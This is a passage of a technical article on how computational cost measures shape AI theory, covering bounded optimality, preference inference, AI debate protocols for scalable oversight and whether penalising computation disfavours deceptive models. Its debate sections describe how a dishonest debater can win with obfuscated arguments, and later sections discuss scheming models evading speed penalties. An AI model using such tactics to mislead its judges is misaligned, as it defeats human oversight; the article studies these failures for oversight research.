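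For ordinary computational problems, where a correct answer is worth more the sooner it arrives, a program meets this looser standard exactly when its worst-case running time has the lowest possible order of growth. Which programs qualify therefore doesn't depend on constant factors in the machine's speed, though it can depend on the machine's design. In the earlier task of comparing zeros and ones, for example, the halving method qualifies on a machine with one tape but not on a machine with two. For other kinds of problems, Russell and Subramanian only speculate that good designs will remain stable over a wide range of speeds.

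A faster machine can also make up for not knowing the deadline. A universal program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. To match a program designed for a 5-second deadline, it must finish the 8-second program, which takes 15 seconds in total. A machine four times as fast does this in under 4 seconds. Four times the speed is enough for any deadline, because rounding up to the next power of two less than doubles the time, and running the earlier programs less than doubles it again. The universal program still needs a signal that the deadline has arrived, or some other rule for when to stop.

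### Limits set by the environment

Bounded optimality treats the agent's machine as separate from the world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this separation. It begins with an agent that gets a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory for each action. It then has the environment compute the agent, so the environment determines how much time and memory the agent has.

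Let π₁ be the agent's initial program and π_t whatever occupies its place in the environment at time t. The value of a history up to time t − 1 is

V(π₁…π_(t−1)) = Σ ρ(π_t | π₁…π_(t−1)) · [γ_t · u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t)],

summed over every possible π_t. Here ρ gives the environment's probabilities, u is the utility and γ_t is the weight on time t. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value.

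In Orseau and Ring's Game of Life example, an agent starts as a block of cells and gets a utility of 1 at each time step while a pattern called its "heart" survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy it. The agent has no separate allowance of computing steps. Its calculations follow the same rules as the gliders, and it has to react before a glider arrives.

The proposal still limits the length of the initial program, because otherwise the best agent might be infinitely long. The designer doesn't have to choose how heavily to penalize time or memory use, but does have to know the environment's rules well enough to specify ρ. Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about our universe to do this.

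### Inferring what a person wants

An AI system that learns a person's values from their choices also needs a model of the person's limits. Suppose a chess player falls into a trap and loses a queen. The player might want to lose, perhaps to encourage a child, might look only one move ahead, or might tend to forget lines of play they have already examined. The table shows, in idealised form, how each kind of player would respond to different traps.

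| What it takes to see the trap | Wants to lose | Looks one move ahead | Forgets earlier lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| examining one short line | falls in | avoids it | avoids it |
| examining one long line | falls in | falls in | avoids it |
| comparing many short lines | falls in | avoids it | falls in |

A system can't tell from a single mistake on a long line whether a player wants to lose or just doesn't plan far ahead. More games help only if the system considers the right kind of limit. If it measures the player's limits only by planning depth, it can't attribute a mistake that involves many short lines to those limits, and it could conclude that a forgetful player wants to lose. Using the wrong cost measure for a person can therefore lead the system to infer the wrong goal.

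More data can't solve the problem without some assumption about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a planner combined with a reward, where the planner turns the reward into behaviour. At least three absurd pairs fit any behaviour perfectly:

- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing exactly what the person does
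- a planner that ignores rewards and does what the person does, with no reward at all
- a planner that always does the worst thing, with a penalty for doing exactly what the person does

Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because these planner-reward pairs are almost as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. The true pair also has to separate the person's values from their mistakes, which may take a longer description. Penalising running time instead might not help, because the planner that ignores rewards can follow the person's own decision procedure, so it need not take more steps than the true explanation.

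Practical methods therefore restrict the possible planners. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, which makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's value and β measures how reliably the person chooses higher-value actions. If the person has two moves, worth 10 and 9, and β is 1, they pick the better one about 73% of the time. The model predicts the same error rate whether the difference is obvious or appears only after ten moves.

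Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model the limit on computation directly. They assume that a person runs a step-by-step algorithm and stops after some unknown number of steps, and they infer this budget together with the person's goal. Their method matched or outperformed Boltzmann models at inferring destinations from routes, inferring speakers' meanings from their words, and predicting human chess moves. The inferred budgets also correlated with measures of players' skill, their partners' skill and the difficulty of the task, which suggests that the budgets reflect something real about how people think.

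These results don't contradict the impossibility argument, because the choice of algorithm supplies the missing assumption. Because the budget measures time, a person whose main limit was memory might appear to have a different budget in each kind of position, or a different goal.

Even with the right measure, an agent's choices are ambiguous in another way if thinking lowers its utility. Halpern and Pass consider a person who has to guess whether a claim is true, starting from even odds, and who loses some utility with each report they read about it. Suppose a correct guess is worth 1, each report is right 70% of the time, and reading one subtracts 0.03. If the person decides in advance how many to read, the expected utility is 0.67 for one report, 0.694 for three and 0.687 for five. The person should read three and ignore the rest, but an observer who thought that reading was free might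 conclude that the person didn't care about the answer.

The person would make the same choice if a correct guess were worth 10 and each report cost 0.3. The observer can infer only the ratio of these two values from the number of reports the person reads, so the observer needs separate evidence of the cost of reading to tell how much the person values a correct guess.

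## Debate and whose computation is limited

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose answers are too complex for people to check directly. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge with far less computing power picks the winner. Results about debate depend on whether the judge's computation is limited, the debaters' is, or both are, and the first results limited only the judge's.

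### A weak judge and unlimited debaters

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements before a judge decides who won. Training rewards each debater only for winning. This should lead to honesty if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to test.

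For its main theorem, "AI Safety via Debate" replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. It proves that if both debaters play optimally, a debate with a polynomial number of statements can decide any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial memory, even if it takes exponential time.

Suppose a program has 1,000 binary memory cells and runs for about 2^1,000 steps. Alice says it outputs "yes", and Bob says it outputs "no".

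1. Alice writes down what the memory contains at the start, halfway through and at the end.
2. If her answer is false, at least one half of the run doesn't lead from the contents she gave for its beginning to those she gave for its end. Bob names that half.
3. Alice writes down the contents midway through that half, Bob names a false quarter, and so on.
4. After about 1,000 rounds, a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

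If Alice is telling the truth, Bob never has a false half to name. The judge reads about 1,000 descriptions of 1,000 bits each, although the run is far too long for any computer to carry out. Debates of this kind can't decide problems outside PSPACE, because a program could try every possible debate one at a time and reuse the same memory. The result is the same on all the usual machine models because they are polynomially equivalent.

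### What the honest debater has to compute

Irving and colleagues also use halving to count the prime numbers below 2^n. Alice states the total count and the count for the lower half, and Bob names the half whose count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For n = 200, this takes about 200 rounds. But Alice has to know the total count, and computing it takes roughly 2^100 steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite. At a billion billion steps per second, that is about 40,000 years. The theorem doesn't count these steps because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

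A dishonest debater can exploit the other's limits. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which they had found in debates between people. In these arguments, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong, and there are too many steps to search.

For example, a fast test shows that RSA-2048, a number from a factoring challenge, is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater could always tell which only if they could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, since a judge might learn that factoring is much harder than running the test. However, they could build less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were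 studying.

In their recipe, the debater asserts many relevant sub-claims, each of which is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that 20 of them are all true is about one in a million. The debater therefore almost certainly has a false assumption to build on, but doesn't know which one it is.

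An honest argument can be just as long, and can also fail if any one step is wrong. If one step in a million is false, a judge who checks steps at random needs about 690,000 checks for an even chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a randomised polynomial-time program can check. The judge is the same in both cases, so the favourable result for PSPACE depended on not counting the debaters' computation.

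### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) counts three costs separately: the honest debater's running time, the judge's running time and the number of human judgements the judge requests. The honest debater must win within its time limit, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computation. The paper models human judgement as a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. The debaters predict its answers, so only the judge's questions take up a person's time.

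In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out a whole computation of T steps, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol uses cross-examination, so the judge and debaters can question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. The honest debater needs order T log T steps, and the judge needs order l log T steps, where l is the length of a question to a person. The number of human judgements is constant, however large T is.

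Obfuscation fails here because Alice has to write out every step, so an honest Bob can check them all. But this limits the method to arguments a debater can write out in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation can be short in a form an AI can judge but far too long to write out in a form people can judge.

Suppose a claim splits into nine sub-claims, each of which splits into nine more, and so on for six levels, giving 9^6, or 531,441, claims at the bottom. Doubly-efficient debate can settle the original claim with one human judgement, but the debaters have to work through all 531,441. With twelve levels, they would have to work through about 282 billion, still for one human judgement. The protocol therefore needs very few human judgements but a very large number of machine steps, so how efficient it is depends on which we count.

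People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the main theorem allows random answers and adds a stability condition. Let M be a randomised program that takes T steps and can ask people questions. M is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of a "yes" by at most δ on every question changes the probability that M accepts by at most Kδ. If such a program decides a problem, so does a debate with cross-examination in which:

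- the honest debater takes order K²T log T steps
- the judge takes order K² + l log T steps
- the judge requests order K² human judgements
- the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, which repetition can raise.

If K is a constant, so is the number of human judgements. But for an arbitrary program, K is only guaranteed to be at most of order T, which would allow order T² human judgements, more than M could request in its own T steps. The theorem saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

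Even a constant number of human judgements can be large. In the published protocol, Alice states how likely people are to say "yes" at each step, and if Bob objects, the judge polls people to check. With K = 1, this takes about 20 million human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer-checked version of the theorem with different constants.

Computational cost can also be measured by the number of bits the judge reads. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the debaters have unlimited computation, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input. For a circuit of 10,000 gates, one debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate, and the other, Bob, names one that is wrong. The judge reads 14 bits to identify the gate and 3 more to check it. Another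 protocol follows a single path through the circuit, and the judge reads about one bit per level, or about 201 bits for a depth of 200. The first protocol requires the judge to read only 17 bits, but Alice has to write a transcript as long as the whole computation.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues try to avoid writing out the full argument. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns them probabilities without having to locate the error.

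1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the sub-claims. Alice gains points if these imply that his earlier estimate was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if they imply the opposite.
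4. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and they repeat the process. After d levels, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into nine sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each sub-claim a 1/9 chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only 1/9. If she does the same again, the error shrinks to about 1/81. Alice's reward is proportional to the error, so she gains very little from obfuscation.

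Bob could also use low probabilities to defeat a true argument, so the protocol needs a stability condition. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If a claim requires all nine sub-claims to be true, ρ is 9. If it requires only a majority and six are true, ρ is 3. At least two of the answers to those six must be wrong to overturn the majority. The expected number of wrong answers among the six is at most 6ε, so the probability of two or more is at most 3ε.

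The theorem has two parts:

- If Alice can answer every sub-claim and her splits are ρ-stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average to p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is any positive number. His circuit needs order q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η² gates, each of which can run Alice's program.

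Only the first part requires stability, so an unstable argument may lose even if it is true, but a false one still can't earn much on average. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the theorem's original definition of stability.

Bob's circuit can still be very large, because its size depends on 1/η² and 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. With ρ = 3 and six levels, an Alice who is always right earns 1/2,187, while one who is right 90% of the time earns at most 90% of that plus η. Telling them apart requires η below about 1/21,870, which puts 1/η² above about 480 million. With nine sub-claims, 2^(3q) is about 134 million. Bob's work still counts as efficient under the theorem because q is constant and the total is polynomial in the other quantities.

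Circuit size also doesn't count the computation needed to find Bob's strategy. The proof builds the strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates with the true answers, which takes exponential computation. It shows that a small circuit exists, but not that training would find it. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Beth Barnes praised the formal work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things a safety argument would need.

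### Sampling sub-claims instead of checking them all

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same stability condition in a simpler protocol. Alice splits the claim and answers every sub-claim. Bob wins at once if the split isn't ρ-stable at the answers she gives. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, giving higher probability to those that matter more to the conclusion. If Alice's original answer is false, he reaches a false answer at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average.

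In the earlier example, suppose Alice says at every level that six of the nine answers support her conclusion. If she is lying, at least two of those six are false, so Bob picks a false one with probability at least 1/3. After six levels, he catches her in at least one of every 729 debates on average. Each debate needs 54 answers from Alice and one human judgement.

| Method | Answers from Alice | Human judgements |
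|---|---|---|
| People check every bottom claim | 0 | 531,441 |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 531,441 | 1 |
| Random sampling, until it catches a lie | 39,366 | 729 |

If we count all of Alice's answers equally and ignore Bob's work, sampling uses fewer resources than doubly-efficient debate as long as a human judgement counts as less than about 676 of her answers. Above that threshold, doubly-efficient debate uses fewer. If the conclusion requires all nine sub-claims to be true, as in a mathematical proof, ρ is 9 and sampling could take 531,441 debates.

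Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs at least order ρ^d questions. This count includes the questions that Bob answers by predicting what people would say, so the result is consistent with the single human judgement in doubly-efficient debate.

### Removing the opponent and learning from verdicts

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. They replace the pair with a single prover that the judge doesn't trust. If the prover is limited to polynomial time, and changing up to a fraction ε of the human answers would not change the result, the judge needs only on the order of 1/ε human judgements. For ε = 1%, that is a constant multiple of 100. No such method works for every computation, because the judge must check every answer when the result depends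 on all of them.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) states that any debate with an efficient honest opponent reduces to a single-prover argument with the same guarantees. A natural reduction has the judge run the opponent's program, which adds the opponent's computation to the judge's.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) counts the wrong answers that debaters give while they learn. Debaters may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists. In some cases, opposing debaters never learn the right answers, but cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts from the judge can also cause more mistakes than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning, where k wrong labels add little more than k mistakes in the long run. For any constant d, there are debate problems where k wrong verdicts cause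 at least order d · k mistakes.

The table lists the main limits and their consequences.

| Setting | Who is limited, and in what unit | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | judge: polynomial time | optimal play decides all of PSPACE |
| Original debate with limited debaters | judge and debaters: polynomial time | obfuscation can succeed, and only conclusions in MA can be trusted |
| Debate with few bits read | judge: order log n bits | still all of PSPACE, if the debaters are unlimited |
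| Doubly-efficient debate | honest debater: order K²T log T steps; judge: order K² human judgements | the honest side is favoured even against an unlimited liar, but has to work through the full argument |
| Prover-estimator debate | Bob: circuit size, with calls to Alice's program | obfuscation earns little on average, but true arguments need stable splits |
| Random sampling | Bob and judge together: order ρ^d questions about human judgement | a fixed chance of catching any lie, with large savings only when ρ is well below q |
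| Learning from verdicts | debaters: number of mistakes in training | a winning strategy may exist but be impossible to learn |

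## Is any cost measure principled?

The reversals in the earlier proposals would matter less if designers had an independent reason to prefer one cost measure. Such a reason might come from the equivalence of machine models, abstract complexity theory, physics, the value of time to the agent, or the process that selects the system. Each source suits some of the four roles (weight, limit, class and price) better than others.

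### Polynomial equivalence

The invariance thesis is a good reason to use polynomial time in a definition such as that of logical inductors, because the definition then doesn't depend on the choice of machine. The thesis can't justify a weight, a penalty or a fixed limit on computation, because these depend on the constants and exponents that it ignores.

Constant factors in running time are especially unstable on Turing machines. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) describes a classic result in which a machine with a larger alphabet does the same work in 1/c as many steps, because each cell holds several of the old symbols. Suppose an agent loses one unit of utility per million steps, and its program takes 40 million steps on a short input. Packing ten old steps into each new one would cut the penalty from 40 units to about 4, although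 the machine would need a much longer table of rules. Fixing the size of the alphabet would prevent this, but the choice of size would also be arbitrary.

Even the class of problems solvable in polynomial time depends on which machines count as reasonable. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, note that quantum computers can compute the same functions as Turing machines, but that most researchers expect quantum computers to solve more problems in polynomial time. A logical inductor that had to avoid exploitation by quantum traders might therefore have to learn some facts sooner, such as the factors of large numbers.

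### Blum's axioms

In 1967, Manuel Blum proposed a theory of computational cost that doesn't specify a machine. Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, start with a numbered list of programs that covers every computable function. A measure gives program i a cost Φ_i(n) on input n, and it has to satisfy two axioms:

1. Φ_i(n) has a value exactly when program i halts on input n.
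2. Some program can decide, for any i, n and m, whether Φ_i(n) = m.

The number of steps satisfies both axioms, since we can run a program for m steps and see whether it halts on the last one. Memory does too, if we leave the cost undefined for a program that never halts. A rule that gives every program a cost of 0 on every input breaks the first axiom, as does description length, because both assign a cost even to programs that never halt. A rule that gives a cost of 0 exactly when the program halts breaks the second, because checking the cost would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

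Theorems based on these axioms hold for every such measure, so they don't depend on an arbitrary choice. For example, for any two measures, some computable function converts a program's cost under one into an upper bound on its cost under the other, for all but finitely many inputs. Hartmanis and Hopcroft acknowledge that this means little in practice, because the function can grow arbitrarily fast.

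The axioms are too permissive to rank programs. The square of the number of steps is a valid measure, and so is 2 raised to the number of steps. We can even take running time and change the cost of one chosen program to zero, and both axioms still hold if that program always halts. So for any deceptive program that always halts, some valid measure gives it the lowest possible cost.

### Tasks with no fastest program

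Blum's speed-up theorem states that for any computable function r, there is a computable function f with no best program. Every program i for f has a rival j that also computes f, with

Φ_i(n) ≥ r(Φ_j(n)) for all but finitely many n.

If r(t) is 2^t, then whenever the first program takes 2^t steps on a large enough input, the faster program takes at most t. Another program is faster still, and so on without end.

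Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove this first for memory on a Turing machine:

1. Define h(1) = 1 and h(n) = r(h(n − 1)) + 1, so that each value of h is larger than r of the one before.
2. To compute f(n), find the first program i, among those not yet crossed off, that uses fewer than h(n − i) cells on input n. Choose f(n) to differ from that program's output, and cross the program off.
3. A program that computes f can never be crossed off, so program i must use at least h(n − i) cells on large inputs if it computes f.
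4. For any k, some program computes f in at most h(n − k) cells on large inputs. It stores a table of what happens to the first k programs and simulates only the later ones.
5. Setting k to i + 1 gives program i a rival that uses at most h(n − i − 1) cells. By the definition of h, program i uses more than r of that number.

Each faster program in this proof needs a longer table. For large speed-ups, no procedure can produce a list of programs for f that contains, for every program that computes f, a much faster one.

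There may therefore be no model that is fastest on all possible inputs. On a finite set of inputs and a fixed machine, some program always takes the fewest total steps, because a count of steps can't decrease forever, but that program may be a lookup table. A smallest circuit always exists, because a circuit has a fixed number of inputs and a whole number of gates.

The theorem doesn't show that ordinary tasks lack a fastest program. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* points out that Blum's function is artificial, and Hartmanis and Hopcroft show that many functions have programs that no other program can beat by more than a certain amount.

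### Limits that can rise without effect

The gap theorem shows that for any computable function r with r(x) ≥ x, there is an increasing time limit t(n) such that every function computable within r(t(n)) steps is also computable within t(n) steps. For example, if r(x) = 2^x, raising the limit from t(n) to 2^(t(n)) steps does not allow any more functions to be computed.

In the proof, t(n) is a value such that none of the first n programs has a running time above t(n) and at most r(t(n)). Suppose r(5) = 32 and the first three programs take 5, 40 and a billion steps on some input. A limit of 5 works, because none of them takes between 6 and 32 steps. Such a gap always exists because there are only finitely many programs to check for each input, and the second axiom ensures that a program can find it.

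These limits are very unusual functions. With ordinary limits, raising the limit from n² to n³, for example, does allow more functions to be computed. The theorem is therefore a problem for a definition that allows any computable limit, but not for one that specifies polynomial time.

### A canonical volume of computation

In 2022, a contributor to the Alignment Forum suggested thinking of speed as a volume. If every step of every halting computation were written on an infinite napkin, each step would take up one unit of space. For circuits, each gate would take up one unit. The contributor left open whether some measure would give a computation the same volume in every machine model, much as a Haar measure gives a set the same volume after any shift within a mathematical group.

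The earlier task of comparing zeros with ones shows why this is difficult. For a string of a million symbols, moving from one tape to two divides the number of steps for matching by about 250,000 but doesn't change the number for halving, so no single factor converts step counts between the two machines. We could define volume as the number of steps on one particular machine, but then we would have to choose the machine, and volume was supposed to remove that choice.

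Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* reaches a similar result for description length. Let s be a string of a million random bits. If coin flips supply the program, an ordinary universal machine prints s with probability about 2^(−1,000,000). We can build another universal machine that prints s if the first bit of its program is 0 and imitates the ordinary machine if it is 1. This machine prints s at least half the time.

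The second machine seems unnatural, and Müller tried to capture this by measuring how hard machines are to imitate. The second machine needs one bit to imitate the first, but the first needs all of s to imitate the second. If machines imitated one another at random forever, the share of time spent on each might serve as its natural weight. Müller proved that these long-run shares don't exist, because the process can keep moving along an endless sequence of machines that each almost always imitate the next. Müller also argues that every other method must fail, because renaming the output strings turns any natural machine into another that is equally natural. Speed priors have the same problem because they penalize length as well as time.

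### Energy and erased bits

Every real computer uses energy, takes up space and sends signals, so physics might provide a measure that isn't just a convention. Around 1960, Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules. No such minimum applies to reversible operations, whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs.

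Vitányi (2005), in *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing*, explains how to make any program reversible. The new program records every step, copies its answer and then runs backwards to clear the record. The minimum energy therefore depends on the number of erased bits, not the number of steps. To turn x into y, the minimum number of bits that have to be irreversibly supplied or erased is, up to a logarithmic term,

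C(x|y) + C(y|x),

where C(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. This depends only on x and y. An honest model and a deceptive one that give the same answers therefore have the same minimum, however many steps the deceptive one spends on scheming.

Energy and time can also rank methods differently. Suppose a 1,000-bit program can generate a record of a million bits. Replacing the record with the program and then erasing the program reduces the minimum energy by a factor of 1,000, but finding that program could take an exponential number of steps. Vitányi proves that for some records, the minimum energy falls repeatedly as the time limit rises.

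Real hardware uses far more energy than the minimum, so its energy use follows the number of operations more closely. But the energy per operation changes with technology. According to Vitányi, it fell from about 10^(−2) joules around 1940 to about 10^(−17) in 2005, which was still over 3,000 times Landauer's limit. A measure that gave each joule a fixed weight would have counted the same operation for 10^15 times less in 2005 than around 1940.

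### Distance and signal delay

Physics also limits how fast processors can communicate. Vitányi's *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers* (1987) considers 2^n processors of equal volume. However tightly they are packed, some are at a distance of order 2^(n/3) from each other, and no signal travels faster than light. A computation that uses exponentially many processors therefore can't finish in polynomial time, even if its circuit is shallow.

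The average length of the wires depends on the network. Suppose each processor has a volume of one cubic unit. If 2^30 processors are connected like the corners of a 30-dimensional cube, so that each has 30 neighbours, the average wire must be at least nine units long by Vitányi's bound. In a tree, the average can be below about four units. These bounds hold even if wires have no volume and can pass through anything.

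Vitányi concludes that realistic models of computation should also count communication. *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024) does this by making the time to move data proportional to the distance. This gives the delay-based circuit prior a physical basis that gate count and depth lack.

However, physics does not determine how to weigh energy, delay and volume against each other, and its absolute limits are too loose to help. In relativity, for example, a user who accelerates away from a coasting computer and back ages less than the computer, so the user waits less for the answer. Borsten and Kim show that the radiation an accelerating user experiences limits this gain, but for a user who can survive radiation no hotter than room temperature, their formula still allows a speed-up of about e^(10^14) in one second of the user's time.

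### Does a quantum world need a quantum reference machine?

Wei Dai raised this question about the first draft of BoMAI, which multiplied a world-model's weight by a constant β for each step of computation. Describing the exact state of 50 two-state quantum particles takes 2^50 numbers. If β is 0.999, a classical world-model that takes one step per number gets a penalty of about 1.6 trillion bits, while a quantum machine that could do the same work in 10,000 steps would get a penalty of about 14 bits.

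Michael Cohen answered that the classical simulation still takes a finite number of steps, so the theorem holds. Dai replied that the agent might never get enough data to overcome the penalty. In the meantime, a world-model containing an intelligent being with its own goals might rank highest by using fast classical shortcuts. Raising β towards 1 would reduce the penalty on the exact simulation, but it would also nearly remove the penalty on the being's extra steps.

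Cohen suggested treating the best predictions available within k steps as if they were the true probabilities. The agent could then become useful long before it found the exact physics. Cohen argued that if this reasoning failed, a safe value of β would make the agent useless rather than dangerous.

Counting memory instead of steps avoids most of this problem. A classical machine can simulate a quantum circuit in polynomial memory by adding up the contributions of the circuit's possible histories one at a time, although this can take exponential time. The published version of BoMAI counts memory, so it needs a quantum reference machine less than a speed prior does.

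### The value of a computation

Decision theory offers a way to derive the price of computation from the task. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that an agent treat each calculation as an action with a value of its own:

value = expected utility of the best choice after the calculation − expected utility of the best choice now − cost of the time.

Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which is worth 10, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. Without calculating further, the agent should take A. If it first calculates B's value, it takes B when B is worth 14 and A otherwise, for an average of 12. The calculation is therefore worth 2 before subtracting for delay. If it takes 30 seconds and each second of delay reduces the value by 0.05, its net value is 0.5. On a machine half as fast, its net value is −1, so the agent should choose A immediately.

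This cost measure depends on how long the real machine takes and how much the delay matters, not on an idealised machine. The same approach can justify a limit when the task has a real deadline.

Estimating the value of a calculation also takes time. In the example, a 12-second estimate would lose the agent 0.6, more than the net gain of 0.5. The agent could first estimate whether the estimate is worthwhile, but that would take time too, and the regress has no natural end.

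A simple rule can stop the regress but may lead to mistakes. Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is worth 16 if two conditions are both true and 4 otherwise. Each condition has an independent 50% chance of being true. Checking one condition can raise B's expected value to at most 10, which only ties with A, so an agent that considers one check at a time will never start. Yet checking both is worth 1.5 on average before computational costs. The designer could instead work out a good rule in advance, as in bounded optimality, but then the designer has to do the computation.

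The derived penalty also has no necessary connection to safety. If scheming takes an extra microsecond, its penalty will be close to zero however much harm it does. Adding the harm to the penalty would mean penalizing deception itself, which requires a way to detect it. This approach also doesn't provide a weight yet. One forum commenter suggested deriving the exchange rate between program length and time from the benefit of accurate predictions and the cost of time, but couldn't find a way to do it.

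### Whatever the selecting process penalises

Developers could instead use the penalty applied by the process that selects the system. For a neural network, this means the biases of gradient descent. For a brain, it includes its energy use and the slowness of its signals. A penalty that training doesn't apply has no effect on the result. This is the only one of the five approaches that tries to predict which systems will appear.

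Some alignment researchers have suggested that penalizing computation could also help with safety. Human values developed in brains under pressure to limit computation, so a search under similar pressure might find similar values. The usual reply is that human values also depend on a lot of information in genes and culture, which a penalty on computation doesn't provide. People also deceive each other, so this pressure didn't eliminate deception.

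An accurate description of the penalty therefore does not guarantee safety, and it may stop being accurate when developers change the architecture or training method.

The table shows how far each approach can justify each use of a cost measure.

| Justification | Weight | Limit | Class | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial equivalence | no | no | yes, among classical machines | no |
| Blum's axioms | no | no | only for extremely broad classes | no |
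| Physics | only after choosing a physical quantity | yes, for a real budget of energy or space | helps decide which machines count | only with an exchange rate |
| Value of computation | no known derivation | yes, for a real deadline | no | yes, if estimating the value is cheap |
| Selecting process | yes, as a description | only if the process imposes one | no | only if the process charges one |

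### Requiring agreement across a family of measures

Another approach is to accept a conclusion only if it holds for every measure in a stated family. Designers then don't have to defend a single measure, and if a measure reverses the conclusion, they learn which assumption the conclusion depends on.

The family can't include every measure that satisfies Blum's axioms, because some give a chosen deceptive program a cost of zero. A narrower family could consist of measures that rise with both steps and memory. *Monoidal computer II* (2014) offers some support for this choice by suggesting that time and memory together span a natural class of "normal" measures. If an honest program takes 1,000 steps and 100 cells, and a deceptive one takes 1,100 steps and 110 cells, every measure in this family assigns the honest program a lower cost. If the deceptive program uses only 90 cells, the measures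 disagree about which program costs less. Adding description length or other machines to the family would make agreement rarer.

Quantum computing offers a model of this kind of agreement between cost measures. *Effective Geometry, Complexity, and Universality* (Brown, Freedman and colleagues, 2021) considers circuits whose gates can act on any number of qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, with a cost for each gate that depends on that number. A five-qubit gate can be replaced by roughly 64 two-qubit gates. If two-qubit gates cost 1 each, raising the cost of a five-qubit gate from 100 to a million makes almost no difference, because the lowest-cost circuit won't use it. Lowering the cost to 10 would make a difference, because the gate would then cost less than its replacement.

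A unicycle that has to park z units to its side illustrates the same idea. Rolling costs 1 per unit and turning costs 1 per radian, while sliding sideways may cost anything from 1 per unit to infinity. When z is large, the lowest total cost is z if sliding costs the same as rolling, and about z + 2 if sliding is impossible. When z is tiny, the two totals can differ by an enormous factor.

Brown and colleagues conjecture that many measures of quantum complexity likewise nearly agree on large computations. *Polynomial Equivalence of Complexity Geometries* (2022) proves the weaker result that a broad class of these measures is polynomially equivalent to counting gates. According to *Quantum complexity in gravity, quantum field theory, and quantum information science* (2025), the measures in this class differ greatly over short distances but give approximately equal results over long ones.

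Even close agreement between cost measures might not rule out deception. If one measure assigns 1,000 to an honest model and 1,001 to a deceptive one, another measure that agrees to within 2 units can still rank them differently. Such small differences are likely to matter, because scheming may add only a small fraction to a model's computation.

Requiring robustness can also be too strict, because training applies particular penalties, not every penalty in a family. If developers knew that a training process penalised only steps, they would have no reason to reject a result about steps just because it fails for memory.
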